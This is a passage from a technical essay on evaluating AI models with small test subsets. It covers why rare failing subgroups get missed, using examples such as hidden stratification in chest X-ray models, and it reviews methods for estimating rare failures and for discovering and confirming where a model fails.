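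This makes the estimates better on average but much worse for an unusual subgroup. If the model gets 3 of 30 items in the subgroup right, the observed accuracy is 10%, but the combined estimate is 54%. If the evaluator tests only two items and the model fails both, the estimate is 85%, which is unlikely to cause concern. If the observed accuracy stayed at 10%, the evaluator would need to test about 250 items from the subgroup to bring the estimate down to 20%.

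The pull towards the mean is weaker if the evaluator accounts for the failing subgroup when setting $A$. With 50 subgroups, one with an accuracy of 10% raises $A$ from 0.0025 to about 0.015, and the estimate for 3 right answers out of 30 falls from 54% to 23%. But the other 49 estimates are then also pulled less towards the mean, so they become noisier.

Regression can predict a subgroup's accuracy from its properties, using results from other questions that share them. Suppose a model gets 90% of all customer questions right, 88% of refund questions and 86% of questions in Welsh. Subtracting the two shortfalls, 2 and 4 points, from 90% predicts 84% for refund questions in Welsh. This is a reasonable guess if the two difficulties add up. If the model fails only on refund questions in Welsh, the estimate hides the failure until the evaluator has tested enough of these questions to override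 the prediction.

Methods that use IRT to fill in untested items have the same weakness. Their prediction for a subgroup depends mostly on how earlier models of similar ability performed on that subgroup, so it can miss a failure unique to the target model. The evaluator should report the raw count next to any combined estimate, because "3 out of 30" is a clear warning even when the estimate is 54%.

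### Selection methods that leave out rare items

In the 2% example, a subset without the subgroup overestimates the model's accuracy by 1.7 points on average. This bias is hard to notice because the standard error of accuracy on 100 random items is 2.5 points. By the earlier distance calculations, such a subset is also no farther from the full set than many random draws. A method that minimises the score error or the distance therefore gains little by including the subgroup. Ling and colleagues list poor coverage, which an accurate average does not reveal, among the main risks of benchmark compression.

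A subset chosen from cluster centres can miss a subgroup even when the features separate it clearly. Suppose 980 ordinary items are spread evenly between 0 and 10 on some feature, and 20 odd items lie at 12. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance from items to their cluster centres. With five clusters, the minimum is about 474, which it reaches by grouping the odd items with about 140 ordinary ones. Giving the odd items their own cluster would leave four for the ordinary items and raise the total to 510.

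The shared cluster is centred at about 9.6, so an ordinary item represents it. If the target model gets that item right, the estimate counts all 20 odd items as right too, which adds at most two points to the score. An item chosen at random from the cluster would be odd about 12% of the time. With six clusters, the odd items would have their own cluster.

Filters for informative items, such as mRMR, exclude rare cases in a different way. They rarely choose items that nearly every source model gets right, so if a new model fails on a subgroup that every earlier model could handle, the filter will already have removed the items that would reveal the failure.

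Filters based on IRT tend to drop items that weak models get right and strong models miss. This pattern often comes from a wrong answer key, but it can be a real failure of the strong models. Neyman allocation after a small pilot can also stop testing a subgroup too early if the model fails every pilot item from it.

### Hidden stratification in medical images

An evaluator may test hundreds of items from a failing subgroup and still miss the failure if nothing in the data marks those items as a group. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One of their examples was a model that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air and is easy to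 see on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled the test images by whether they showed one.

The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases treated with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. It was therefore worse at finding untreated cases, which are the ones that can be fatal.

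The overall AUC hid this because 80% of the test cases had a drain. Even if the model had guessed at random on cases without a drain, the overall AUC would have been 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.85. By the same calculation, the published AUCs for the two groups combine to 0.91, but the published overall AUC is 0.87, so the three AUCs probably come from slightly different sets of images.

A second model found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of all fractures but about seven of the twelve the model missed. The model also found only 90% of the 38 fractures that were hard to see. With so few cases, the interval for that figure is about 76% to 96%, so the model's accuracy on this subgroup was hard to measure even after a radiologist had labelled the cases.

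Newer models have the same problem with chest drains. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight models pretrained on large image collections. They trained a simple classifier on each model's features and looked separately at small pneumothoraces. These are the results for three of the models.

| Model | AUC, all cases | Small cases found, with drain | Small cases found, no drain |
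|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | 0.964 | 93.9% | 48.3% |
| MedImageInsight | 0.958 | 96.7% | 50.0% |
| MedSigLIP | 0.913 | 95.6% | 50.0% |

Small pneumothoraces without a drain made up 138 of the 2,379 cases. Finding 50% of them instead of 95% lowers the overall detection rate by only 2.6 points. Training all of MedImageInsight further raised its detection rate on these cases to 72%, but most of the other models improved little or not at all.

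A model that finds half of the cases without a drain could still be useful if it rarely raises false alarms, so Li and colleagues go too far when they describe these results as no better than random guessing. The figures are imprecise, with an interval from 36% to 60% for Ark+, but the difference between cases with and without a drain is far too large to be due to chance.

### When labels, features and source models don't help

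Recording more about each item helps only if the evaluator records the right things. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used 22,281 X-rays with unusually detailed records to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across subgroups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and camera position, and from 61% to 92% across 15 subgroups found by a clustering algorithm.

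The lowest of these figures is partly a result of the method, because the clustering used the model's own predictions. The cluster with that figure consists almost entirely of images the model classified as positive, so the model was wrong on 98% of the cluster's images that showed no enlarged heart. The next lowest accuracy was 76%, not far below the 80% from the recorded subgroups.

Two other clusters are better evidence of a hidden subgroup. Their recorded characteristics were similar, but the model detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. The 39% figure has a margin of error of 18 points, but the difference is probably real and may come from something nobody recorded.

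Embeddings may also not separate a failing subgroup from the rest of the data. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that distances between features can miss subtle differences in how an X-ray was taken, even when these differences make a model less accurate. Training tends to make neural networks less sensitive to such differences. If a network does not capture whatever makes another model fail, the failing images are mixed in with the ordinary ones in its embeddings, and no distance or clustering method can separate them.

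A subgroup can go unseen when all the source models fail on it. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested several models on seven findings in chest X-rays, with 432 positive cases of each. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision found none of the pneumothoraces and almost none of the effusions, or fluid around the lung (zero and three of 432). If these two were the source models, nearly all the positive cases of both conditions would have identical columns in the response matrix, and one item could represent them all. Yet MedGemma found 79% of the effusions and only 38% of the pneumothoraces.

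The dataset already named each finding, unlike in the case of the missing chest drains, so Kale and Bajwa only had to report the findings separately to reveal these failures. The two failing models had overall accuracies of 52% and 53% on yes-or-no questions, which was already a warning. MedGemma's overall accuracy was less of a warning, since at 70% it was the highest of the five main models.

### Estimating very rare failures

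Some failures are so rare that even a large random subset will contain few or none. To estimate a failure rate $p$ with a standard error of $\varepsilon$, an evaluator needs about $p/\varepsilon^2$ random items. If a model fails once in 100,000 attempts, the evaluator needs 10 million items to get a standard error of a tenth of that rate. By the rule of three, showing only that the rate is below one in 100,000 requires 300,000 items with no failures.

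Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduced these numbers by sampling more often where a model fails. They tested three fairly small models on nine templates for school mathematics problems, varying the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each template. For each problem, they took the most common of up to 24 answers, which removes many random slips but keeps mistakes that the model makes consistently.

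The remaining failures often had a common cause. In one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such values automatically:

1. Draw problems with every value of each name or number equally likely, and see which ones the model fails.
2. Make the values in the failed problems slightly more likely, correcting for how often the method drew them.
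3. Repeat this ten times, then mix the result with a uniform draw.
4. Estimate the failure rate with inverse-probability weights.

Suppose 1% of problems contain a number that makes a model fail a tenth of the time, and the model never fails on the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.1%. If half of the draws come from that 1%, each failure counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. The variance of a single draw falls from about 0.001 to 0.000019, so the evaluator needs about a fiftieth as many problems for the same precision.

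The largest saving in the experiments was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. The median saving across 52 combinations of model, template and number of answers was only about 2.8-fold when 10% of the draws were uniform. The method saved little when failures were spread out, as they often are for weaker models or with fewer answers per problem.

The method also depends on finding every important cause of failure. If 10% of 10,000 draws are uniform, the rule of three implies that those roughly 1,000 draws can't rule out an undiscovered cause that makes the model fail on 0.3% of problems. Kim and colleagues compared their intervals with an almost exact failure rate and reported only settings in which the 99% intervals contained that rate 98% to 100% of the time. An evaluator couldn't do this check on a new model without already knowing its failure rate.

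Despite the title, most of the measured failure rates were well above one in 100,000. On one template, they were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math. These differences help distinguish models that all score above 99.9%, but each rate is based on the most common of 16 answers, so a user who asks once would probably see more failures.

### Forecasting failures before they occur

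In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that hadn't yet appeared in testing. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still answer it once in a million attempts. They define a request's elicitation probability, $p$, as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Even when $p$ is low, a failure can become likely over many requests. If 100,000 requests each have a $p$ of one in 100,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one produces the behaviour.

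The method converts each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation. It then assumes that the logarithm of the share of requests above a score falls along a straight line:

$$\ln \Pr(\psi_i > \psi) = a\psi + b$$

Setting the share to $1/n$ gives a forecast for the riskiest of $n$ requests, $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$. Suppose the line puts the riskiest of 100 requests at a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 at $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in $n$, so the forecast is about 0.2% for 10,000 requests and 1.7% for 100,000.

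Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, which is easy to calculate but misses harmful answers worded differently. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

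The forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and that the riskiest requests continue the same trend. A rare type of request could break that trend. If it makes up one request in 10,000, an evaluation with 900 requests has a 91% chance of containing none, while a deployment with 90,000 would contain about nine.

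## Methods for locating where a model fails

An evaluator who knows how often a model will fail still has to find out which inputs it is likely to fail on. They can predict the model's results on untested items, look for items unlike those in the subset, or sort known errors into groups. All three methods produce guesses, which the evaluator has to check on new items.

### Predicting failures on untested items

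Some methods for estimating a score also predict the target model's result on every untested item, and these predictions can suggest where the model is weak. In 2023, Vivek and colleagues used Anchor Point Maps to display the predictions from the regression version of Anchor Points. Each dot on a map is an item, and its colour shows the target model's predicted confidence. Dots are close together if the source models' results on those items are strongly correlated.

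One test used 60 source models to map 872 film reviews, then ran Falcon-7B on 30 of them, called anchors. Predictions based on those 30 matched 92% of its answers on the other 842. In another test, on pairs of questions that might or might not mean the same thing, predictions from 30 anchors matched 89% of one model's answers and 76% of another's. The first model gave more correct answers overall, but it failed in one region of the map where the second was mostly right.

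A map can have high agreement and still miss every failure. If a model gets 92% of the reviews right, a map that predicts it gets all of them right will be correct 92% of the time. More useful measures are the share of the model's errors that the map predicts and the share of predicted errors that are real.

Vivek and colleagues also found a small group of reviews, in a sparse part of the map, that the anchors predicted badly. This happened across different random seeds and numbers of anchors, so an unlucky choice of anchors doesn't explain it. Each prediction comes from the anchor that correlates best with the item, but an unusual item may not correlate well with any anchor. Clustering also tends to miss small isolated groups, as in the k-means example in the previous section.

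The evaluator can partly anticipate this problem by using the source models' results to list the items that correlate weakly with their anchors, then testing some of those items directly. This won't help when two items correlate strongly across the source models but the target model fails only one of them.

### Finding inputs that the subset leaves out

The witness function, which came up earlier with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), shows where a subset has too few or too many items. For an item $x$, it is the average similarity to the full set $U$ minus the average similarity to the subset $S$:

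$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y \in U} k(x,y) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x' \in S} k(x,x')$$

A positive value means that the subset under-represents items like $x$. In the earlier example, 98% of the items had feature 0, 2% had feature 1, and the subset contained only the first kind. With a similarity of 0.607 between the two kinds, the values are

$$f(1) = 0.98 \times 0.607 + 0.02 \times 1 - 0.607 \approx +0.008$$

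$$f(0) = 0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0.607 - 1 \approx -0.008$$

The positive value identifies the missing group, although many random subsets are just as far from the full set overall.

MMD-critic (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) summarises a dataset with two kinds of examples, prototypes and criticisms. Prototypes are typical items, chosen to keep their MMD from the full set low, much as in kernel herding. Criticisms are items that the prototypes represent badly, chosen for the largest absolute values of the witness function. An extra term discourages choosing criticisms that resemble each other. For two criticisms with similarity $s$, this term is $\ln(1-s^2)$, which is about −0.4 for a similarity of 0.6 and −3.9 for 0.99.

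An evaluator choosing more items to test should use the signed value rather than the absolute value. In the example, the missing group and the main group have the same absolute value, but only the missing group needs more items.

Criticisms are unusual inputs, and the model may handle them well. In a set of dog photographs, the criticisms included dogs in costumes and a black-and-white picture, which a good classifier might still recognise. The witness function can also miss failures on ordinary inputs. If a model fails on questions about refunds in euros and the subset has plenty of similar questions about dollars, the function's value for the euro questions will be close to zero.

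There is little evidence about how much criticisms help people. In a pilot study, participants assigned a new animal picture to one of six groups. They were right 87.5% of the time after seeing prototypes and criticisms, 75% after seeing only prototypes, and 55% after seeing random examples. But only three or four people took part, according to Jitkrittum's (2017) slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*. The study also tested whether people understood the data, not whether they could find a model's errors.

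### Subgroup discovery

Subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, starts from a model's actual errors. It usually has four steps:

1. Embed every item that the model has been tested on.
2. Cluster the items by both content and error.
3. Describe what the items in a cluster with many errors have in common.
4. Collect new items that fit the description and check whether the model does worse on them.

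A simple way to do the second step is to treat the error as an extra feature. If $e_x$ is 1 when the model gets item $x$ wrong and 0 when it gets it right, the squared distance between two items becomes

$$d^2(x,y) = \|x-y\|^2 + c^2(e_x-e_y)^2$$

With $c = 0$, the clusters depend only on content, so items the model fails on may be mixed with similar items that it gets right. With a very large $c$, the algorithm separates errors from correct answers before grouping items by content. The evaluator has to choose a value in between.

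The fourth step is necessary because some clusters will look bad by chance, like the small subgroups in the previous section. Clustering by error worsens this problem because it groups errors together by design.

### Are the discovered groups real?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people could identify a model's real weaknesses by looking at groups of data found by an algorithm. They trained a model to detect objects in photographs and used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find the groups. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images and described where they thought the model did badly. Some of the groups were instead random selections of images on which the model had failed.

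The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 points below its overall accuracy on that kind of object.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, so a developer who acted on them without checking could waste a lot of effort.

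Groups that were easy to describe were no more likely to be real weaknesses. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select the errors within a group and leave out similar images that the model gets right. For example, a cluster might contain 20 photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong, even if it recognises the broccoli in most other such photographs.

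People also described the same images differently. Three students saw each group of images, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups the algorithms produced. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions.

The percentages of correct descriptions may be somewhat too high. The researchers measured general accuracy for each kind of object on the 100 images that best matched a simple phrase such as "a photo of a train". These images were probably typical and therefore easier than average, which would make other groups look worse by comparison. The researchers also left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each, so the study provides little evidence about rare groups.

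### Starting from descriptions

In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) reversed the usual order by describing the images before looking for groups. An image-tagging model gave each photograph tags such as "black", "hang" or "branch". For each kind of object, they then checked combinations of up to four tags. A combination counted as a failure mode, meaning a recurring kind of error tied to a describable kind of input, if it met three conditions:

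- Enough images had all the tags, for example at least 30.
- The model's accuracy on them was much lower than on that kind of object overall, for example by 30 points.
- Removing any one tag gave a noticeably easier group.

The third condition keeps irrelevant tags out of the description. One classifier recognised 86% of apes but only 42% of black apes hanging from a branch. These are its accuracies on new images of apes:

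| Tags in the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| black | 73% |
| hang | 70% |
| branch | 69% |
| black, hang | 56% |
| hang, branch | 56% |
| black, branch | 55% |
| black, hang, branch | 41% |

The new images are important because the search covered so many combinations. With about 100 tags, there are roughly four million combinations of up to four tags. If a model's true accuracy is 86%, the chance that it scores at least 30 points lower on 30 images is about one in 70,000. Most combinations have too few images to qualify, but a few of the rest could still pass by luck. Accuracy on the new images was nearly the same, so luck is an unlikely explanation here.

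Rezaei and colleagues also showed why clusters of embeddings can be hard to describe. In a set of face photographs, two images that shared at least five attributes were farther apart than a random pair 34% of the time. A cluster based on distance can therefore leave out images that fit its description and include others that don't.

PRIME can find only failures that the tags describe. It also discards tags that appear in fewer than 50 to 200 images, depending on the dataset, which removes many of the rare groups that a small subset is likely to miss.

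Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, used a large list of ready-made sentences instead of tags. They split the images into easy and hard sets by the model's confidence, clustered each set separately, and matched each hard cluster with the nearest easy one. They then looked for sentences that fitted the hard cluster better than the easy one. For example, if both clusters show streets but only the hard one shows rain at night, they would select "a rainy night" rather than "a street".

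One version ranks sentences by how much more similar they are to the hard cluster than to the easy one. This can favour a sentence that fits neither cluster but fits the easy one especially badly, so another version also requires a high similarity to the hard cluster. The method needs no correct answers, which is useful for new data. But if the model is confident and wrong, its errors end up among the easy images, and the method will probably miss them.

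### Weakness profiles for language models

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organises a benchmark's questions into a tree of abilities. A language model describes the ability each question requires, without mentioning the question's details. The method embeds these descriptions, clusters them with k-means, and keeps splitting each cluster until every question has its own branch. A language model then summarises each branch, working up from the individual questions.

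The evaluator chooses an accuracy threshold and tests whether the model is significantly below it on each branch. A branch counts as a weakness only if the model is also significantly below the threshold on every sufficiently large sub-branch. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic arithmetic within it, the search continues into the smaller branches and may find that the problem is abstract algebra. Branches with few questions give weak evidence, so the method can't confidently identify very small failing groups.

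On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. Zeng and colleagues compared their method, EvalTree, with two others that also use language models to describe weaknesses. The tested models scored lower on the abilities EvalTree found than on those the other methods found, even on questions that the methods hadn't used to find the weaknesses. EvalTree was also usually better at recovering weaknesses that the researchers had planted in artificial results.

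The significance tests don't correct for the number of branches, so some branches may look like weaknesses by chance. Zeng and colleagues suggest choosing a stricter threshold to allow for this, but checking each weakness on new questions is safer.

A low score may also reflect a problem with the evaluation. In EvalTree's analysis of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on one branch about sensitive communication. Many of the prompts in that branch were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Training GPT-4 to fix this apparent weakness might have made it less safe.

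EvalTree needs the target model's results on the whole benchmark to find weaknesses, but it builds its tree from the questions alone. An evaluator with a limited budget could therefore build the tree first and draw a few questions from each large branch, as in stratified sampling.

### Can these methods recover known weaknesses?

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested discovery methods on weaknesses that could be identified from existing labels. It measured a group's coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group, and its error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. The table applies both measures to the 1,000 customer questions from the first section.

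| Questions | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 60 | 540 | 41% | 0.11 |
| Delivery | 78 | 312 | 53% | 0.25 |
| Currency refunds | 10 | 0 | 7% | infinite |

Most of the errors are on delivery questions, even though the model usually gets those right. The model fails every question about currency refunds, but there are few of them, so they add little to the error total. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as a weakness if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the items wrong. By that rule, only currency refunds would be a weakness.

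On 4,900 school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, GPT-4o had one such weakness, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 had five, which together accounted for 37.6%. Another language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well descriptions produced by automatic methods matched the known weaknesses. Across seven combinations of models and subjects, showing GPT-4o the wrongly answered questions and asking what they had in common gave an average rating of 3.6, while a method that clustered embeddings averaged 2.9. Descriptions rated 3 often left out something important.

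These ratings measure only whether a method found the known weaknesses. They score each known weakness by its best match among the method's proposals, so additional false proposals don't lower the rating. Proposals from a highly rated method therefore still need the test on new items.

Stringham and colleagues also studied whether people could use the descriptions. Twenty participants predicted which multiple-choice questions GPT-3.5 would get wrong, before and after learning about its weaknesses. Eighteen improved. But on questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because participants applied descriptions that didn't fit. The study had no control group that answered twice without the teaching, so practice may explain some of the overall improvement.

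Newer methods also look at how a model fails. *ProbeLLM* (2026) embeds failures so that similar mistakes are close together, clusters them, and describes each cluster by comparing failures at its edge with similar questions that the model got right. The clustering algorithm treats isolated failures as noise, so it may miss a rare failure mode unless there are several examples of it. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to identify what went wrong in each answer, then sorts the mistakes into a hierarchy.

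A few kinds of mistake can account for many errors. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), three simple filters caught 51.7% of the errors that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made when writing code for a compiler. One of them checked only for three operations that don't exist, and it caught 35% of the errors. The full set of 20 filters caught about 74%.

Sorting mistakes this way can help a developer fix them, but it doesn't show which inputs cause them. If 35% of a model's errors are invented operations, the evaluator still needs to know which requests lead to them and how often the model handles similar requests correctly.

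### Testing where failures are likely

Once the evaluator suspects where a model fails, testing there is much more efficient than drawing more random items. Suppose a failing group makes up 2% of the full set and the evaluator has found one of its members. If half of the ten items most similar to it also belong to the group, testing those ten finds five more members. Finding five by random sampling would take about 250 items on average.

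The evaluator can also make new items by changing existing ones. *Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022) rotates, blurs, hides or shuffles parts of images, or replaces their backgrounds. Each test depends on an assumption about the correct answer, for example that people can still recognise a cougar after half of the image's patches are rotated. If they can't, a wrong answer from the model may not be a real failure.

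Du and colleagues cite an estimate that small test subsets reveal only 5% to 10% of the errors found with the whole dataset. A random subset with 5% to 10% of the items would contain about that share of the errors anyway. But the evaluator only needs to see enough errors of each kind to recognise it. Du and colleagues also recommend examining groups that the model handles well, which can help show why it finds a similar group difficult.

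Targeted items shouldn't count towards the overall score as if they were random. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 200 random items (10%) and on 50 of 100 targeted items. Pooling them gives a failure rate of 70/300, or 23%, more than twice the estimate from the random items. If every item had a known chance of selection, the evaluator could correct this with inverse-probability weights. Items chosen by hand or written specially have no known chance of selection, so the evaluator has to report their results separately.

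The evaluator can also combine the results if the targeted items are a random draw from a group of known size. Suppose the group makes up 4% of the full set. The 200 random items include eight of its members, with four failures, and 192 other items, with 16 failures. The combined estimate is

$$0.04 \times \frac{4+50}{8+100} + 0.96 \times \frac{16}{192} = 10\%$$

The standard error falls only from 2.1 points to 1.9, because the group is a small part of the full set. The targeted items are much more useful for measuring the group itself. The 95% interval for its failure rate is 22% to 78% with eight members and narrows to 41% to 59% with 108.

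Targeted items can also make comparisons between models unfair. Suppose models A and B each fail on 10% of the full set, and B also fails on half of the items that A fails. If the evaluator collects the items that A fails, A gets all of them wrong but B gets only half wrong. B then looks much better, although they are equally accurate on the full set.

### A random part and a targeted part

An evaluator who wants both a score and a list of weaknesses can divide the available tests. With 300 tests, for example, 200 could go to random items and 100 to targeted ones. If the failure rate is about 10%, this split makes the score only slightly less precise, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 4.2 points instead of the 3.4 that 300 random items would give.

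The evaluator should draw the random part without regard to the target model's suspected weaknesses and compute the score from it alone, unless valid weights are available for the other items. The target model's errors on the random items are also a good starting point for the search, together with the source models' failures and items that the witness function identifies as under-represented. Using the random items to guess where the model fails doesn't bias the score, as long as the evaluator doesn't then change which of them count.

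Of the 100 targeted tests, the evaluator might use 40 to explore and save 60 to check the two most likely weaknesses, with 30 fresh items for each. Before running the fresh items, the evaluator should write down what belongs in each group and how many errors will count as confirmation. Suppose the threshold is eight errors out of 30. If the model's failure rate in a group were the usual 10%, it would reach the threshold only 0.8% of the time. At a true rate of 50%, it would almost always reach it. At 30%, it would do so about 72% of the time, so a group that falls short may still be a moderate weakness.

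Fresh items can come from the untested part of the full set, but a rare group may not have enough left. A 2% group in a benchmark of 1,000 has only 20 members, and the search may already have used most of them. The evaluator then has to collect or write more. Ideally, someone who knows the group's description but hasn't seen the model's errors would do this, because seeing the errors may lead a person to write items too similar to them.

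If the model does well on the fresh items, the description of the failure is probably wrong or too broad. A narrower description may still explain the original errors. For example, the model might handle most refunds in foreign currencies but fail when the exchange rate changed between the purchase and the refund. The evaluator would then need new items to test the narrower description.
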